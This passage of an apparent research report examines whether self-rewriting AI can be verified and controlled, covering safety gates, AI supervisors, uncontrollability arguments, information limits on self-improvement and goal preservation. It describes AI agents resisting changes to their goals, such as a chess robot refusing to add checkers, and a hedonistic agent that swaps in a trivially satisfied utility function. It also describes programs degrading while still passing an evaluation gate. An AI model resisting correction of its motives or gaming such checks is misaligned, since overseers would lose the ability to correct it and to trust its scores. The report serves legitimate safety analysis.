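Designers can make the limits as large as they like and vary them from case to case, but the amount of checking can still be enormous. For agents that interact with an environment, Moser and colleagues get the same guarantee by having the evaluator check every possible course of events up to a fixed length. With ten possible observations at each of twenty steps, there can be 10²⁰ courses of events to check.

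The guarantee also covers only the measured score. A program that gives the right answer one step after the limit scores the same as one that never answers.

### How accepted updates can make a program worse

The gap between measured and true scores can grow over several updates. Moser and colleagues give a general construction, which is easy to follow with six tasks. A program's true score is the number of tasks it eventually solves, and its measured score is the number it solves within the time limit.

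The starting program solves all six tasks but takes slightly too long on each. Every update makes the program fast on one slow task but causes it to fail another.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

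A gate that evaluates the measured score perfectly accepts all three updates because that score rises each time, even though the program loses half of its real ability. The score does not reflect the loss because the loss affects only answers that arrive after the limit. None of the programs examines the gate or tries to deceive it.

Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. With a long enough limit, the scores would be 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the gate would reject the first update. But for any fixed limit, some programs are slow enough to produce the same pattern. It is an open question how fast the loss could grow if the updates adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

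This kind of loss is limited because every task that a program solves in time also counts towards its true score, so the true score can never fall below the measured one. In the example the two scores are equal at 3, so any further rise in the measured score would also raise the true score. Tests that leave out some situations guarantee no such minimum, because a program can pass every test and still behave badly in all the omitted situations.

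### Whether safety survives the next rewrite

Each of these results compares a proposed program with the current one. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether a safe program will still be safe after it rewrites itself. He represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns the text of any program into the text of its successor. Safety can be any property of a program's behaviour that meets a few conditions.

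His theorem covers rules under which programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike. It also requires that a program that never answers any input be unsafe and have an unsafe successor, and that at least one safe program have an unsafe successor. For such a rule, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its successor has the same safety status. This follows from Rice's theorem, because the answer depends only on the program's behaviour and is yes for some programs and no for others.

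Gumbau Mezquita illustrates the conditions with a simple rule. A program counts as safe if it answers every input. The rule produces a successor that answers the input 0 just as the old program did and answers no other input. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so a program's status stays the same exactly when it was already unsafe. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine that for every program.

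He also claims that even if a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. This does not follow, and his own example contradicts it. In that example, a safe program always has an unsafe successor, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The undecidability comes entirely from not knowing whether the current program is safe.

The claim is true of some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it prints 0 on input 0, and the rule produces a successor that responds to each input n as the old program responded to n + 1. The successor's response to 0 is then the old program's response to 1. The old program's safety doesn't determine that response, and no algorithm can work it out for every safe program. Whether a certificate of safety can carry over to the next version therefore depends on how the system rewrites itself.

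Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, which he regards as narrow AI. The original board-game program is a counterexample to the claim about certification. Its play can change after each defeat, but its four lines are enough to prove that every later version will choose a legal move and finish its turn. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a system limited to a small set of permitted changes can fall outside his theorem, but he considers the limit a loss of generality.

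Being able to do many things is a different kind of generality from being free to rewrite oneself in any way, but this view treats them as the same. Given the right program to run, an interpreter can compute anything that any program can compute, without any change to its own code. A system with fixed code could likewise do a wide range of intellectual work.

Another proposal is to have one AI supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it watches will have blind spots, while one strong enough will be just as hard to verify. Adding more supervisors only moves the problem to the top one. His theorem about such chains assumes that every supervisor also rewrites itself. He argues that a supervisor needs enough computing power to represent the system it watches, but this gives no reason to assume that it rewrites itself. A supervisor with fixed code falls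 outside the theorem, although it still cannot judge every possible program correctly.

### From undecidable to uncontrollable

Some writers conclude from results like these that nobody could fully control a general AI, even in principle. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca and colleagues assume that programmers have an exact and perfectly reliable set of strategies for preventing harm to people. They argue that even then nobody could guarantee containment of a superintelligence, because doing so would require solving the halting problem, which is undecidable. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues claim to prove from undecidability that misalignment is inevitable and full control is impossible. They propose relying on diverse competing agents that keep one another in check.

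Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion by focusing on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He agrees that people can verify and fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, but argues that where human survival is at stake, there is "no such thing as partial safety". He also cites the economist Joshua Gans's point that if people face a control problem when they switch on a more powerful AI, so does an AI that switches on one more powerful than itself. Rice's theorem still applies when an AI builds a much more capable successor.

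Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* presents a research programme that looks for limits to controlling general AI by any means. The page defines general AI partly by a possibility of self-modification that designers cannot remove. It then treats the question of whether the builders have fully determined the system's intentions as undecidable. The definition already contains much of the conclusion, because it excludes an AI that could do most intellectual work but could change itself only in limited ways.

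The theorems about programs limit an AI's foresight. They don't limit its access, because it can install a change whether or not anyone can predict the effects. They also don't determine its willingness, since a reckless system and a cautious one face the same undecidable questions and may act differently. They limit its reach only if it refuses to install changes whose effects it can't predict. Its own caution then rules out some improvements that the theorems would not prevent a less cautious system from making.

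Inferring a general lack of control from limited foresight requires another premise. Ellen quotes a definition on which one system controls another if the first can influence the second to bring about the states the first wants. This requires the controller to have some influence that works and to know that it works, but not to predict what every possible program would do. A driver can steer a car without predicting how every possible vehicle would behave. The undecidability results threaten control in this sense only if the AI may have to deal with arbitrary changes and cannot avoid those it does not understand.

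### Changes that a system can analyse

An AI could reject any change whose effects it cannot work out. Moser and colleagues stress that their impossibility theorems are worst-case results and do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted kinds of change. The board-game program with only 361 possible rules was restricted in this way.

Melo and colleagues propose to build AI only from parts and operations that are proven safe and proven to stay safe when combined. From a finite set of these, designers could build infinitely many systems without having to test an arbitrary program. Halting is a simple example. Each layer of a typical neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers does too, and therefore halts. An agent that calls such a network in a loop may run forever, but limiting the number of rounds guarantees that it halts.

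Melo and colleagues also suggest a filter. Suppose a program called the judge can decide whether any single output is acceptable. The system passes each output through the judge before acting, and replaces a rejected output with a harmless default. If both the AI and the judge always halt, every output will be acceptable by the judge's standard, and nobody has to predict the AI's behaviour in advance. But the filter has to stay in place when the AI rewrites itself. They regard writing the judge as the main practical difficulty. A series of individually acceptable outputs could also do harm together.

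Rejecting changes that are hard to analyse might leave a system with almost no room to improve. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) examines whether a gate can keep approving changes indefinitely while the total risk stays limited. It compares classifiers, which assess a change by its measurable features, with verifiers, which approve a change only after proving it safe. Both kinds of gate test whether a change is safe, not whether it is an improvement.

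Let δₙ be the probability that a classifier accepts an unsafe change at step n, and let aₙ be the probability that it accepts a safe one. If safe and unsafe changes overlap in their features, the two probabilities are linked:

aₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

Here C is a constant and β is between 0 and 1, and both depend on the overlap. To keep the total risk finite, the classifier has to become stricter over time. Suppose δₙ is 1/n² and β is 3/4. Then aₙ is at most C/n^1.5, and its values add up to at most about 2.6 × C over infinitely many steps. The classifier therefore approves only a limited number of safe changes, on average, before it effectively stops approving any. Scrivens notes that the argument does not cover some schedules on which the risk falls more slowly. In his model, a classifier allowed to accept about one in a million unsafe changes will accept at most about 87 in a million safe ones.

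A verifier can avoid this limit. Scrivens studies one that relies on a bound on how quickly the system's behaviour can change as its weights change. Suppose the current behaviour is at least 2 units from anything unsafe, and moving the weights by one unit changes behaviour by at most 4 units. Any move of less than half a unit is then safe, and the verifier can approve it without running the new system. It rejects larger moves, even if many would also be safe.

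Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with changes confined to 147,456 adjustable numbers. The verifier approved about 35 per cent of the safe changes. Its guarantee against approving an unsafe change depended on an estimate of how quickly behaviour could change. Scrivens had a bound that needed no such estimate, but only for systems with up to 17,408 adjustable numbers. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), the companion paper, describes how to repeat the procedure from each new set of weights, so that many small steps can add up to a large change. It also reports that the guarantee holds only for a stated range of situations, that the safety test for the language model used ten prompts, and that the room for further safe changes can shrink towards nothing.

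These experiments are far from a general AI that redesigns itself, but they show that a gate can accept a useful share of changes without judging every possible change correctly. Yampolskiy quotes a related objection from Yudkowsky that one working design would refute the claim that safe AI is impossible, because that claim covers every possible design. Nobody has produced such a design for general AI, but the undecidability theorems do not rule it out.

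### Machines with finite memory

The halting problem and Rice's theorem apply to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of bits, M, so it can be in at most 2^M different states. If it runs for more than 2^M steps without outside input, it must have repeated a state, and it will then cycle through the same sequence forever. Running a copy for that many steps therefore shows whether it stops. In principle, another computer could find the answer to any question about the behaviour of a real, isolated computer.

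Melo and colleagues reply that the number of steps makes this useless for any machine of ordinary size. They suggest limiting systems to something like 2⁸⁰ states instead of 2^1,000,000. Eighty bits can hold only ten characters of text, yet a million computers that each checked a billion states per second would need about 38 years to check all 2⁸⁰ states. A million bits can hold about a small photograph, and the number of their possible states has more than 300,000 digits.

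They add that checking one computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it. This overstates the memory needed. The checker needs room for a copy of the other machine's memory, a counter of about the same size and a short program, so a little more than twice the memory is enough. A machine cannot check itself in this way, but it could check a successor that used less than half of its memory, if it had the time. If an AI's successors grew with each generation, they would soon be too large for it to check exhaustively.

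Gumbau Mezquita has a further objection to finite memory as a solution. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary statement of first-order logic is true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a guarantee for AI has to hold on whatever hardware the system may have after its next change, so checking one machine at a time is not enough. This matters for an AI that can acquire hardware without limit. An AI confined to a particular data centre has finitely many possible configurations, and the obstacle is again the amount of computation needed to check them.

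Exhaustive checking requires that much computation, but engineers often have better methods. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, far too many to try one by one, yet engineers can prove from its design that it adds correctly. The proof is feasible because people built the circuit from simple parts with known functions. An arbitrary program of the same size might have no structure that such a proof could use, even though its memory is finite.

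## The view that information limits which changes an AI will make

The undecidability theorems concern what an AI can foresee. The commenter royf, who held that an agent can make only "typical" changes to itself, sought a limit on what an AI can become, and based it on probability. An agent that is going to keep working, royf argued, cannot be equally likely to become every possible successor, because most strings of symbols would not run. The probability distribution over its next state, including its code, must therefore be very uneven, with a tiny fraction of the possible programs sharing nearly all of the probability. The other programs remain possible, but the agent will almost certainly never become one of them.

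royf compared overwriting oneself with random bits to setting oneself on fire. The commenter expected that someone could derive a formula for the size of the reachable fraction, or at least an upper limit on its average logarithm, but believed that nobody had done so.

### What follows from staying functional

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026), a speculative attempt to ground intelligence in physics, treats an agent's next state as a probability distribution that depends on its present state and on what reaches it from outside. The underlying physics in the model is deterministic, and the next state is uncertain only because the model leaves out details of the surroundings. Similarly, a program follows its code exactly, so uncertainty about its next state is uncertainty about its inputs.

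Part of royf's claim is true of every probability distribution. At most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of at least one in 1,000, because the probabilities add up to 1. This holds even for an agent that overwrites itself with random bits, since then no program has a noticeable chance of being the result. To be informative, the claim must also distinguish an agent that keeps working from one that has been destroyed.

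If few strings of code run at all, survival narrows down which code an agent can end up with. Suppose an agent's code is 8,000 bits long, about a page of text at 8 bits per character, and only one in 2¹⁰⁰ strings of that length runs. As royf said, an agent that is 99 per cent certain to keep running then has a 99 per cent chance of ending up within that tiny fraction. But the fraction still contains 2⁷⁹⁰⁰ programs, which may include programs with every kind of motive, and survival does not favour any of them over the others.

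Even the assumption fails for neural networks, because the code around the weights multiplies and adds whatever numbers it is given. Nearly every setting of the weights therefore runs, although most produce nonsense. royf wanted a much stronger limit than survival provides, and two stronger limits have short proofs.

### Counting the possible inputs

A deterministic program with the same code and the same input always reaches the same state after the same number of steps. Since there are 2^m possible strings of m bits, a program that has read m bits of input can have at most 2^m different successors at any given step, out of the 2^n programs that are n bits long.

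Suppose the board-game program is 8,000 bits long, and its opponent makes 40 moves in a game with 32 options each time. Choosing among 32 options takes 5 bits, so a game supplies 200 bits. After one game, the program can have at most 2²⁰⁰ successors out of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of that length, or about one in 10²³⁴⁸.

The true number is often far lower, because a program may ignore most of what it reads. The original game player adds 1 to the value of a capture after each defeat and changes nothing else. Ten games have 1,024 possible sequences of wins and defeats, but only the number of defeats affects the program, so it has 11 possible successors.

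The count weights all inputs equally, even though some are much more likely than others. Entropy accounts for these differences by averaging log₂(1/p) over a distribution, where p is the probability of the outcome that occurs. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 1,024 equally likely outcomes has 10 bits. A deterministic program cannot add entropy, so the successor it writes has at most as much entropy as its input.

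If the opponent nearly always plays the standard reply, each move might have an entropy of only a quarter of a bit, or 10 bits for the game. When a source with stable statistics, such as this opponent, produces a long enough sequence, nearly all of the probability falls on roughly 2^H sequences, which information theory calls "typical", where H is the entropy of the whole sequence. This may not hold for an opponent who keeps changing tactics or for a single large surprise.

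A weaker result holds for every distribution. The average of log₂(1/p) is H, so log₂(1/p) is 10H or more with probability at most 10 per cent. At least 90 per cent of the probability therefore lies on at most 2^(10H) outcomes, or 2¹⁰⁰ in this case. This bound is probably the closest to the formula royf expected, and it depends on the entropy of the agent's input.

Two objections from the comment thread now have an answer. A program that copies another agent's code reads that code as input. If the code is n bits long, m is at least n, and the bound no longer excludes anything. Random bits also count as input, so a program that overwrites itself with n of them can become any n-bit program, each with a probability of 1 in 2^n. Both procedures are consistent with the bound because they reach so many programs by taking in so much information.

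An AI with a camera would also pass the bound quickly. A network with 100 billion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 trillion bits, and a video stream of 10 million bits per second delivers that many in less than two days. After that, the bound no longer rules out any setting of the weights, although the training method may still never produce most of them.

The energy needed for a rewrite also adds little limit. Fagan's framework generalises Landauer's principle, under which erasing a bit always releases some heat. At room temperature, the minimum for erasing all 1.6 trillion bits is about five billionths of a joule. Real computers use far more, but not enough to prevent a rewrite.

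### The shortest description of a successor

The second bound uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself. Switching programming languages changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, which is the same for all strings.

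Anyone who has an agent's present code, its input and the number of steps t can recover its successor by running the code on the input for t steps and copying out the result. The instructions for doing so are short and always the same. Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, so if K stands for Kolmogorov complexity:

K(successor) ≤ K(present code) + K(input) + log₂ t + small terms

A closed system, which receives neither input nor random bits, can therefore gain complexity only logarithmically in time. A million steps allow a gain of about 20 bits. A machine that performed a billion steps a second for ten billion years could gain about 88 bits, the equivalent of 11 characters of text. The same machine would need about 40 trillion years to produce a successor 100 bits more complex than itself.

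Fewer than one in 1,000 of the 8,000-bit programs has a shortest description below 7,990 bits, because there are too few descriptions that short to cover more of them. If an agent's own 8,000-bit code has a shortest description of 5,000 bits, nearly all programs of that length are therefore out of its reach as long as it receives no outside information.

This argument has circulated since at least 2008, when Matt Mahoney posted it to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. His message, *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008), listed among the arguments against recursive self-improvement (RSI) that a machine cannot output one of greater algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity. McCabe (2008), in a message with the same title, quotes a counterexample from Peter de Blanc's reply. A machine builds a copy of itself that differs only in its model number, which is higher by 1,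 and each copy does the same. The machines are all different, and only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first, so some machine in the series must be more complex than the first. The earliest such machine was built by one simpler than itself.

The gain is tiny, since a model number in the millions takes only 20-odd bits to write down. Mahoney later gave a version of the argument that allows for this gain. According to Yampolskiy, Mahoney defined a recursively self-improving program as one that outputs an improved successor on request, and proved that the complexity of the nth version grows no faster than log n. The bound holds because anyone can recover version n by starting from the first version and requesting a successor n − 1 times. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

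*A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a message in which Mahoney proposed that self-improvement in the proper sense uses no information that was unavailable at the start. This definition excludes human education and ordinary machine learning, so the logarithmic limit applies to a system that few people would want to build.

The bound also bears on von Neumann's threshold, the complexity above which machines can build machines more complicated than themselves. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring this threshold by the length of the shortest description of a machine that can reproduce itself. By this measure, a line of machines with no outside input could grow more complicated no faster than de Blanc's bound allows. Faster growth would require outside information, such as the random changes von Neumann allowed in the tape.

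Another idea from the comment thread uses neither input nor chance. A program computes the list of all agents similar to itself and switches to the next one every 24 hours. royf objected that no program can compute such a list. That is correct if "similar" means similar in behaviour, which is undecidable in general, but a program can easily list similar texts. About 85 billion texts differ from a given 8,000-bit program in at most three bits, so at one a day the program would take more than 230 million years to go through them.

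This respects the complexity bound, because the number of days is enough to identify each version and takes at most 37 bits. But the procedure would end much sooner, at the first version with a changed bit in the part that switches versions. Restricting the list to versions without such a fault would keep the procedure going, but then the switching part would never change, and, as another commenter noted, neither would the list.

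### Complexity, ability and knowledge

A limit on complexity would matter most if a more capable AI had to be more complex. Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity and Intelligence* that it would not have to be. The laws of physics might fit into about 500 bits, and a program containing them could compute an entire universe, including every civilisation in it. By the mathematical definition of complexity, all those civilisations together would be no more complex than the program. Conversely, a few million random changes to an organism would greatly increase its complexity without making it better at anything.

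Yudkowsky also states that a closed system can never increase in complexity. This overlooks the logarithmic term, but the error does not affect his main point. McCabe made a similar point, that a billion personal computers are hardly more complex than one but can do a great deal more.

An AI can also improve without becoming more complex by becoming faster. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* restates the argument from complexity as the claim that a machine can build only machines that it could already simulate, so it gains nothing by building them. That would be true if the machine had unlimited time, but the machine it builds may run much faster than the simulation. A closed AI could therefore improve a great deal by finding faster programs for tasks it already does slowly.

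A closed AI cannot gain knowledge of the world. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, in bits. Let P_t be a language model after t rounds of training on text that it wrote itself, and let X be the facts it is supposed to learn. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies a standard result, the data processing inequality, to this loop:

I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X)

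Here I(P; X) is the information the model has about X. The new text depends only on the old model and on chance, so neither the text nor a model trained on it can contain more information about X than the old model has. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) derives the same limit, and adds that real loops usually lose information because of finite samples and approximation errors. It describes a model that judged other models' answers and had to infer the standards for judging them without an outside reference. Its judgements got worse during training, although the answers stayed the same.

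The inequality does not cover what a system can gain by reasoning. A game player that knows the rules can calculate that its position is winning, because the answer follows from what it knows. In practice, such calculation can greatly improve a program. The inequality also no longer applies once the system receives any outside signal, such as the result of a real game or an operator's verdict.

Several writers therefore consider an outside standard essential to self-improvement. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a self-improving system must evaluate candidate changes by criteria other than how well they reproduce its current outputs, and that these criteria must stay meaningful as the system changes. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that none of the impossibility results limits what AI can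 achieve through restricted self-improvement under human direction. Such a system is not closed, because the people directing it supply information.

### What an agent cannot foretell about itself

Suppose the board-game program must announce its next move before playing it, and line 3 makes it play a different legal move from the one announced. Whenever it has at least two legal moves, its announcement is wrong. An observer who kept quiet could still predict the program perfectly, so the problem comes from giving the agent the prediction. Karl Popper and the brain scientist Donald MacKay discussed versions of this argument in the mid-twentieth century.

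The example is contrived because the program is built to contradict itself. If line 3 instead made it capture whenever it can, it could announce a capture and then carry it out. A prediction made by simulation can still come too late. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI may be computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to get the result of its thinking than to do the thinking. That may be true of a hard decision, but an AI can know many of its choices in advance from general facts about its code.

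In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney draws a stronger conclusion, that an AI cannot predict a more complex successor and must improve itself by experiment. The argument relies on a result by Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, there is a sequence that it always gets wrong, which can be made by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite bit. Describing this sequence takes only a few more instructions than the predictor, so no program can predict every sequence that is slightly more complex than the program. Mahoney's conclusion goes too far, because Legg's result rules out a method that works for all more complex successors. An AI may still be able to predict what matters about a particular one.

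A self-model with fewer bits than the system it describes cannot distinguish all of that system's states. A model with k bits can be in 2^k states, while a system with n bits can be in 2^n. If k is 1,000 and n is 8,000, each state of the model has to stand for 2^7000 states of the system on average, so the model must leave out most differences between them. The physicist Thomas Breuer proved a related result in 1995, that no measuring device can distinguish all the states of a system that contains it. The size limit affects a model that must track whatever state the system is in. A program can still store a compressed description of its own text, because that description has to fit only one program.

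In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) claim that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. They count an agent as aware of a process if it observes the process and has a predictive model of it. A process that was aware of itself would also have to be aware of its awareness, and so on without end, which is impossible with finite resources. If processes only monitor one another, the whole group is a larger process that nothing monitors.

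The proof is a sketch, and it leaves open whether processes can monitor one another in a circle. The regress is plausible for an agent that tries to follow all of its own activity as it happens, but it does not affect an agent that reads its code, because the code stays fixed and the agent can read it one part at a time. An AI mostly needs to examine its code before making a change.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also report work by David Wolpert on devices that predict, observe or control the universe they are part of. Wolpert found that, however such devices work, there are limits on what they can do, including how far they can control themselves. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that such impossibility results become much less strict when predictions may be uncertain. An AI that is 99 per cent sure how its successor will behave has considerable foresight, even though it can't prove its prediction.

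An AI might also understand itself less well as it improves. Yampolskiy points out that a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and that a system that can analyse itself completely at first may lose that ability as it grows more complex.

### Changes that undermine learning

An AI can also rewrite itself into something that no longer learns reliably. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) uses the theory of machine learning to derive when this happens. In that theory, a learner has a family of possible rules and picks the one that best fits its examples.

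The usual measure of a family's flexibility is its VC dimension, the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. For example, the family of rules of the form "a position is winning if it has more than k pieces" has a VC dimension of 1. With a suitable k, such a rule can label any single position as winning or losing, but no choice of k labels one position as winning and another with more pieces as losing. A family that can fit every possible labelling of any 50 positions has a VC dimension of at least 50.

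If a family of rules can fit its examples however they are labeled, a good fit is no evidence that the chosen rule will work on new cases. If the family's VC dimension is finite, a learner with enough examples can be confident of doing nearly as well as the best rule in the family, whatever distribution the examples come from. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if a single finite limit bounds the VC dimension of every family it might adopt.

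Their agent makes a change only if it can prove that the change will immediately increase its utility. If its utility function rewards a good fit to present data and gives even a small bonus for flexibility, each step towards a more flexible family looks like an improvement, so the agent keeps taking them until it loses the guarantee. Without the bonus, the agent may still lose the guarantee, because nothing stops it from accepting more flexible families.

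Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance rule with two parts. Before the process starts, designers fix a family of rules with a limited VC dimension and set aside some examples for testing. The agent then accepts a change only if both conditions hold:

- the new rule's error rate on the test examples is lower than the old rule's by at least 2ε + τ;
- the new rule belongs to the fixed family.

Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any rule in the family, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. Suppose ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1. The new rule's measured error must then be at least 5 points lower than the old rule's, for example 25 per cent against 30. In that case the old rule's true error is at least 28 per cent and the new rule's is at most 27, so the change lowers the true error by at least 1 point. An error rate can't fall below zero, so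 the agent can accept at most 100 such changes.

In the experiments, an agent with this rule accepted a few early changes and then stopped, while agents without it kept changing and did worse on new examples. The theory assumes examples come independently from a source that never changes, and it treats one kind of self-modification at a time. Learning can also succeed without the guarantee, since large neural networks can often memorise their training data and still do well on new examples.

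On a machine with fixed memory, the VC dimension always has a finite limit. For a family of N rules it is at most log₂ N, since labelling d examples in every possible way takes 2^d rules. In an earlier version of the game player, the opponent could choose from 361 scoring rules, which have a VC dimension of at most 8. If every n-bit program is available, the limit is n, and an agent may never see enough examples for that limit to be useful. Having fewer possible changes can therefore help an agent, because it needs fewer examples to learn which ones are improvements.

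### What counts as the same agent

royf's argument began with an agent that survives. One commenter replied that this has no clear meaning, because every self-modification replaces an agent with a different one, and people count the new one as the same only if it is "sufficiently similar". royf answered that to survive is to remain executable. That definition is clear, but it makes the limit weak, as the 2⁷⁹⁰⁰ remaining programs in the example show.

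Under a stricter definition of survival, an agent survives only as long as it keeps its motives, so no surviving agent ever changes them. But this follows from the definition alone, so we can't infer from it how likely an AI is to change its motives.

In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) asks whether any definition would still hold if a system could rewrite its own test of what counts as itself. He represents the system's update, its test for telling things apart and its description of itself as operators U, D and R. Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. Suppose the game player's test is whether line 1 rewards captures, and the update adds 1 to that reward. Testing before or after the update gives the same result, so U and D commute. But if the update also replaces the test with one for whether line 1 rewards advances, the result can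 depend on the order.

Perrier writes the difference between the two orders as [U, D] = UD − DU. If the self-description is built from the test and from parts that the update leaves alone, he proves that

[U, R] = A₁[U, D]B₁ + A₂[U, D]B₂ + …

where the As and Bs depend on how the description is built. An update that disturbs the test therefore also disturbs the self-description, unless the terms happen to cancel. In such a system, Perrier argues, identity is only "supplemental": whether the later system is the same one depends on what an observer chooses to treat as fixed.

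The algebra allows for features that survive every update, and Perrier accepts this. He also observes that people normally identify software by things outside it, such as version records and institutions, which an AI may be unable to alter. He is right that the part making a change must stay unchanged while it works, but if one kernel can hand over to another, no part has to last forever. An AI might therefore have an unbroken history without any feature that makes it the same agent throughout.

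### Whether the limits exclude a change that an agent would want

If an AI can write out the text of a program it wants to become, it has computed that text from its code and inputs, so the program is already within both bounds. Neither bound can prevent a change that the AI has worked out in full, even if the AI can reach only a tiny fraction of all programs.

Many changes of motive also take so little information that even a closed system could specify them. Turning the 3 in line 1 of the game player into −3 adds one character to the program and reverses how it values captures. Identifying a single bit to change takes 13 bits of information in an 8,000-bit program and 41 in a network of 1.6 trillion bits.

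The limits matter when an AI can describe the result it wants but not the program that would produce it. For example, it might want a successor that speaks a language it has never encountered, or one that beats an opponent it has never seen. The AI cannot work out the missing facts through intelligence alone, so it has to get them from outside. This also applies to some motives, since an AI cannot deliberately adopt a particular person's exact tastes without information about that person.

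royf was still right that a working agent's next state is far from random, but much of the unevenness may come from the agent's own preferences. The game player that turned down −3, for example, did so because of its present rule, although the change needs hardly any information. Calculating how many programs are within reach does not reveal which of them the agent would choose.

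## The view that an AI could change its motives but would not want to

An AI considering a change to its motives can judge the change only by the motives it has now. New motives would usually lead it to do less of what it now wants, so it has a reason to reject them. Writers on AI call this tendency goal preservation. People who expect it can accept that an AI could have full access, reach and foresight, and deny only that it would be willing to change its motives.

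### Where the argument comes from

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. He expected a system that pursues goals to want to understand and improve itself, and then to want to state its goals exactly. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk version of the argument, gives the example of a machine that wants to play both chess and checkers. The machine must decide how much each game counts before it acts, and a utility function records that decision. Omohundro expected that a system with such a function would, in almost every case, protect it from modification.

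*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text of his, describes a chess robot that resists being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Suppose it plays 100 games of chess a week, and the change would make it play 50 of chess and 50 of checkers. The robot judges the change by its present function, which counts only chess, so it compares 100 with 50, even though it would value the checkers after the change.

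In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the argument, someone is offered a pill that would make them enjoy murder. If they took it, they would kill, enjoy it and perhaps be glad they had taken the pill. But a person who now cares about others would refuse it because they are thinking of the victims, and the prospect of being more satisfied afterwards gives them no reason to accept.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made goal preservation part of a wider thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that some means are useful for almost any end. If so, we can predict something about a superintelligence without knowing its goals. J. Dmitri Gallow examined this with an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. He found that even if her desires are chosen at random, being rational about means biases her towards keeping them, though there are important exceptions.

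### A model of agents that choose their successors

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put the argument in mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action that both affects the world and determines what the agent will be at the next step. It then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes of the result.

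The model comes in two versions. In one, the agent chooses its next policy, a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and percepts. In the other, it chooses its next utility function, and its successor follows the best policy for that function. Any such change is possible at any step and costs nothing. This exaggerates what a real AI could do, but deliberately, because an agent that leaves its goals alone when it could change anything will also leave them alone when it can change less. (Even here reach has a limit. There are more policies than programs that could specify them, so the agent cannot choose some of them.)

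Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. An agent that plays better after 1,000 games may still be following the same policy, because a policy can specify different moves after different histories. The theorem below therefore does not cover a network whose weights change under a fixed learning rule, although that is self-modification in the broader sense used in this report.

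At each step the agent gets a utility between 0 and 1, and it gives less weight to later steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the next step counts 0.9 times as much as the present one, the step after that 0.81 times as much, and so on. The highest discounted total the agent can get over an endless future is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in this case.

Everitt and colleagues compare three ways in which an agent might value its future:

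- A *hedonistic* agent rates each step by the utility function that it will have after that step.
- An *ignorant* agent rates every step by its present utility function, and assumes that it will go on following its present policy whatever it installs.
- A *realistic* agent also rates every step by its present utility function, but it predicts that whatever it installs will choose its later actions.

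### The three agents in a match of two games

Suppose a program will play two games. Its utility function, u, gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It wins 80 per cent of games when it tries to win and 10 per cent when it moves at random. During the first game, it can either keep u for the second or replace it with v, which gives 1 to every outcome. A player with v has no reason to prefer any move, so assume it moves at random. Assume also that both games count equally.

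If the hedonistic agent keeps u, it expects 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. If it installs v and keeps it, it will rate both games by v and expects 1 + 1 = 2, so it installs v. It need not try to win the first game, because it will judge that game by v too.

The ignorant agent rates both games by u and believes that it will try to win the second whatever it does. It expects 1.6 from either option, so it may choose either.

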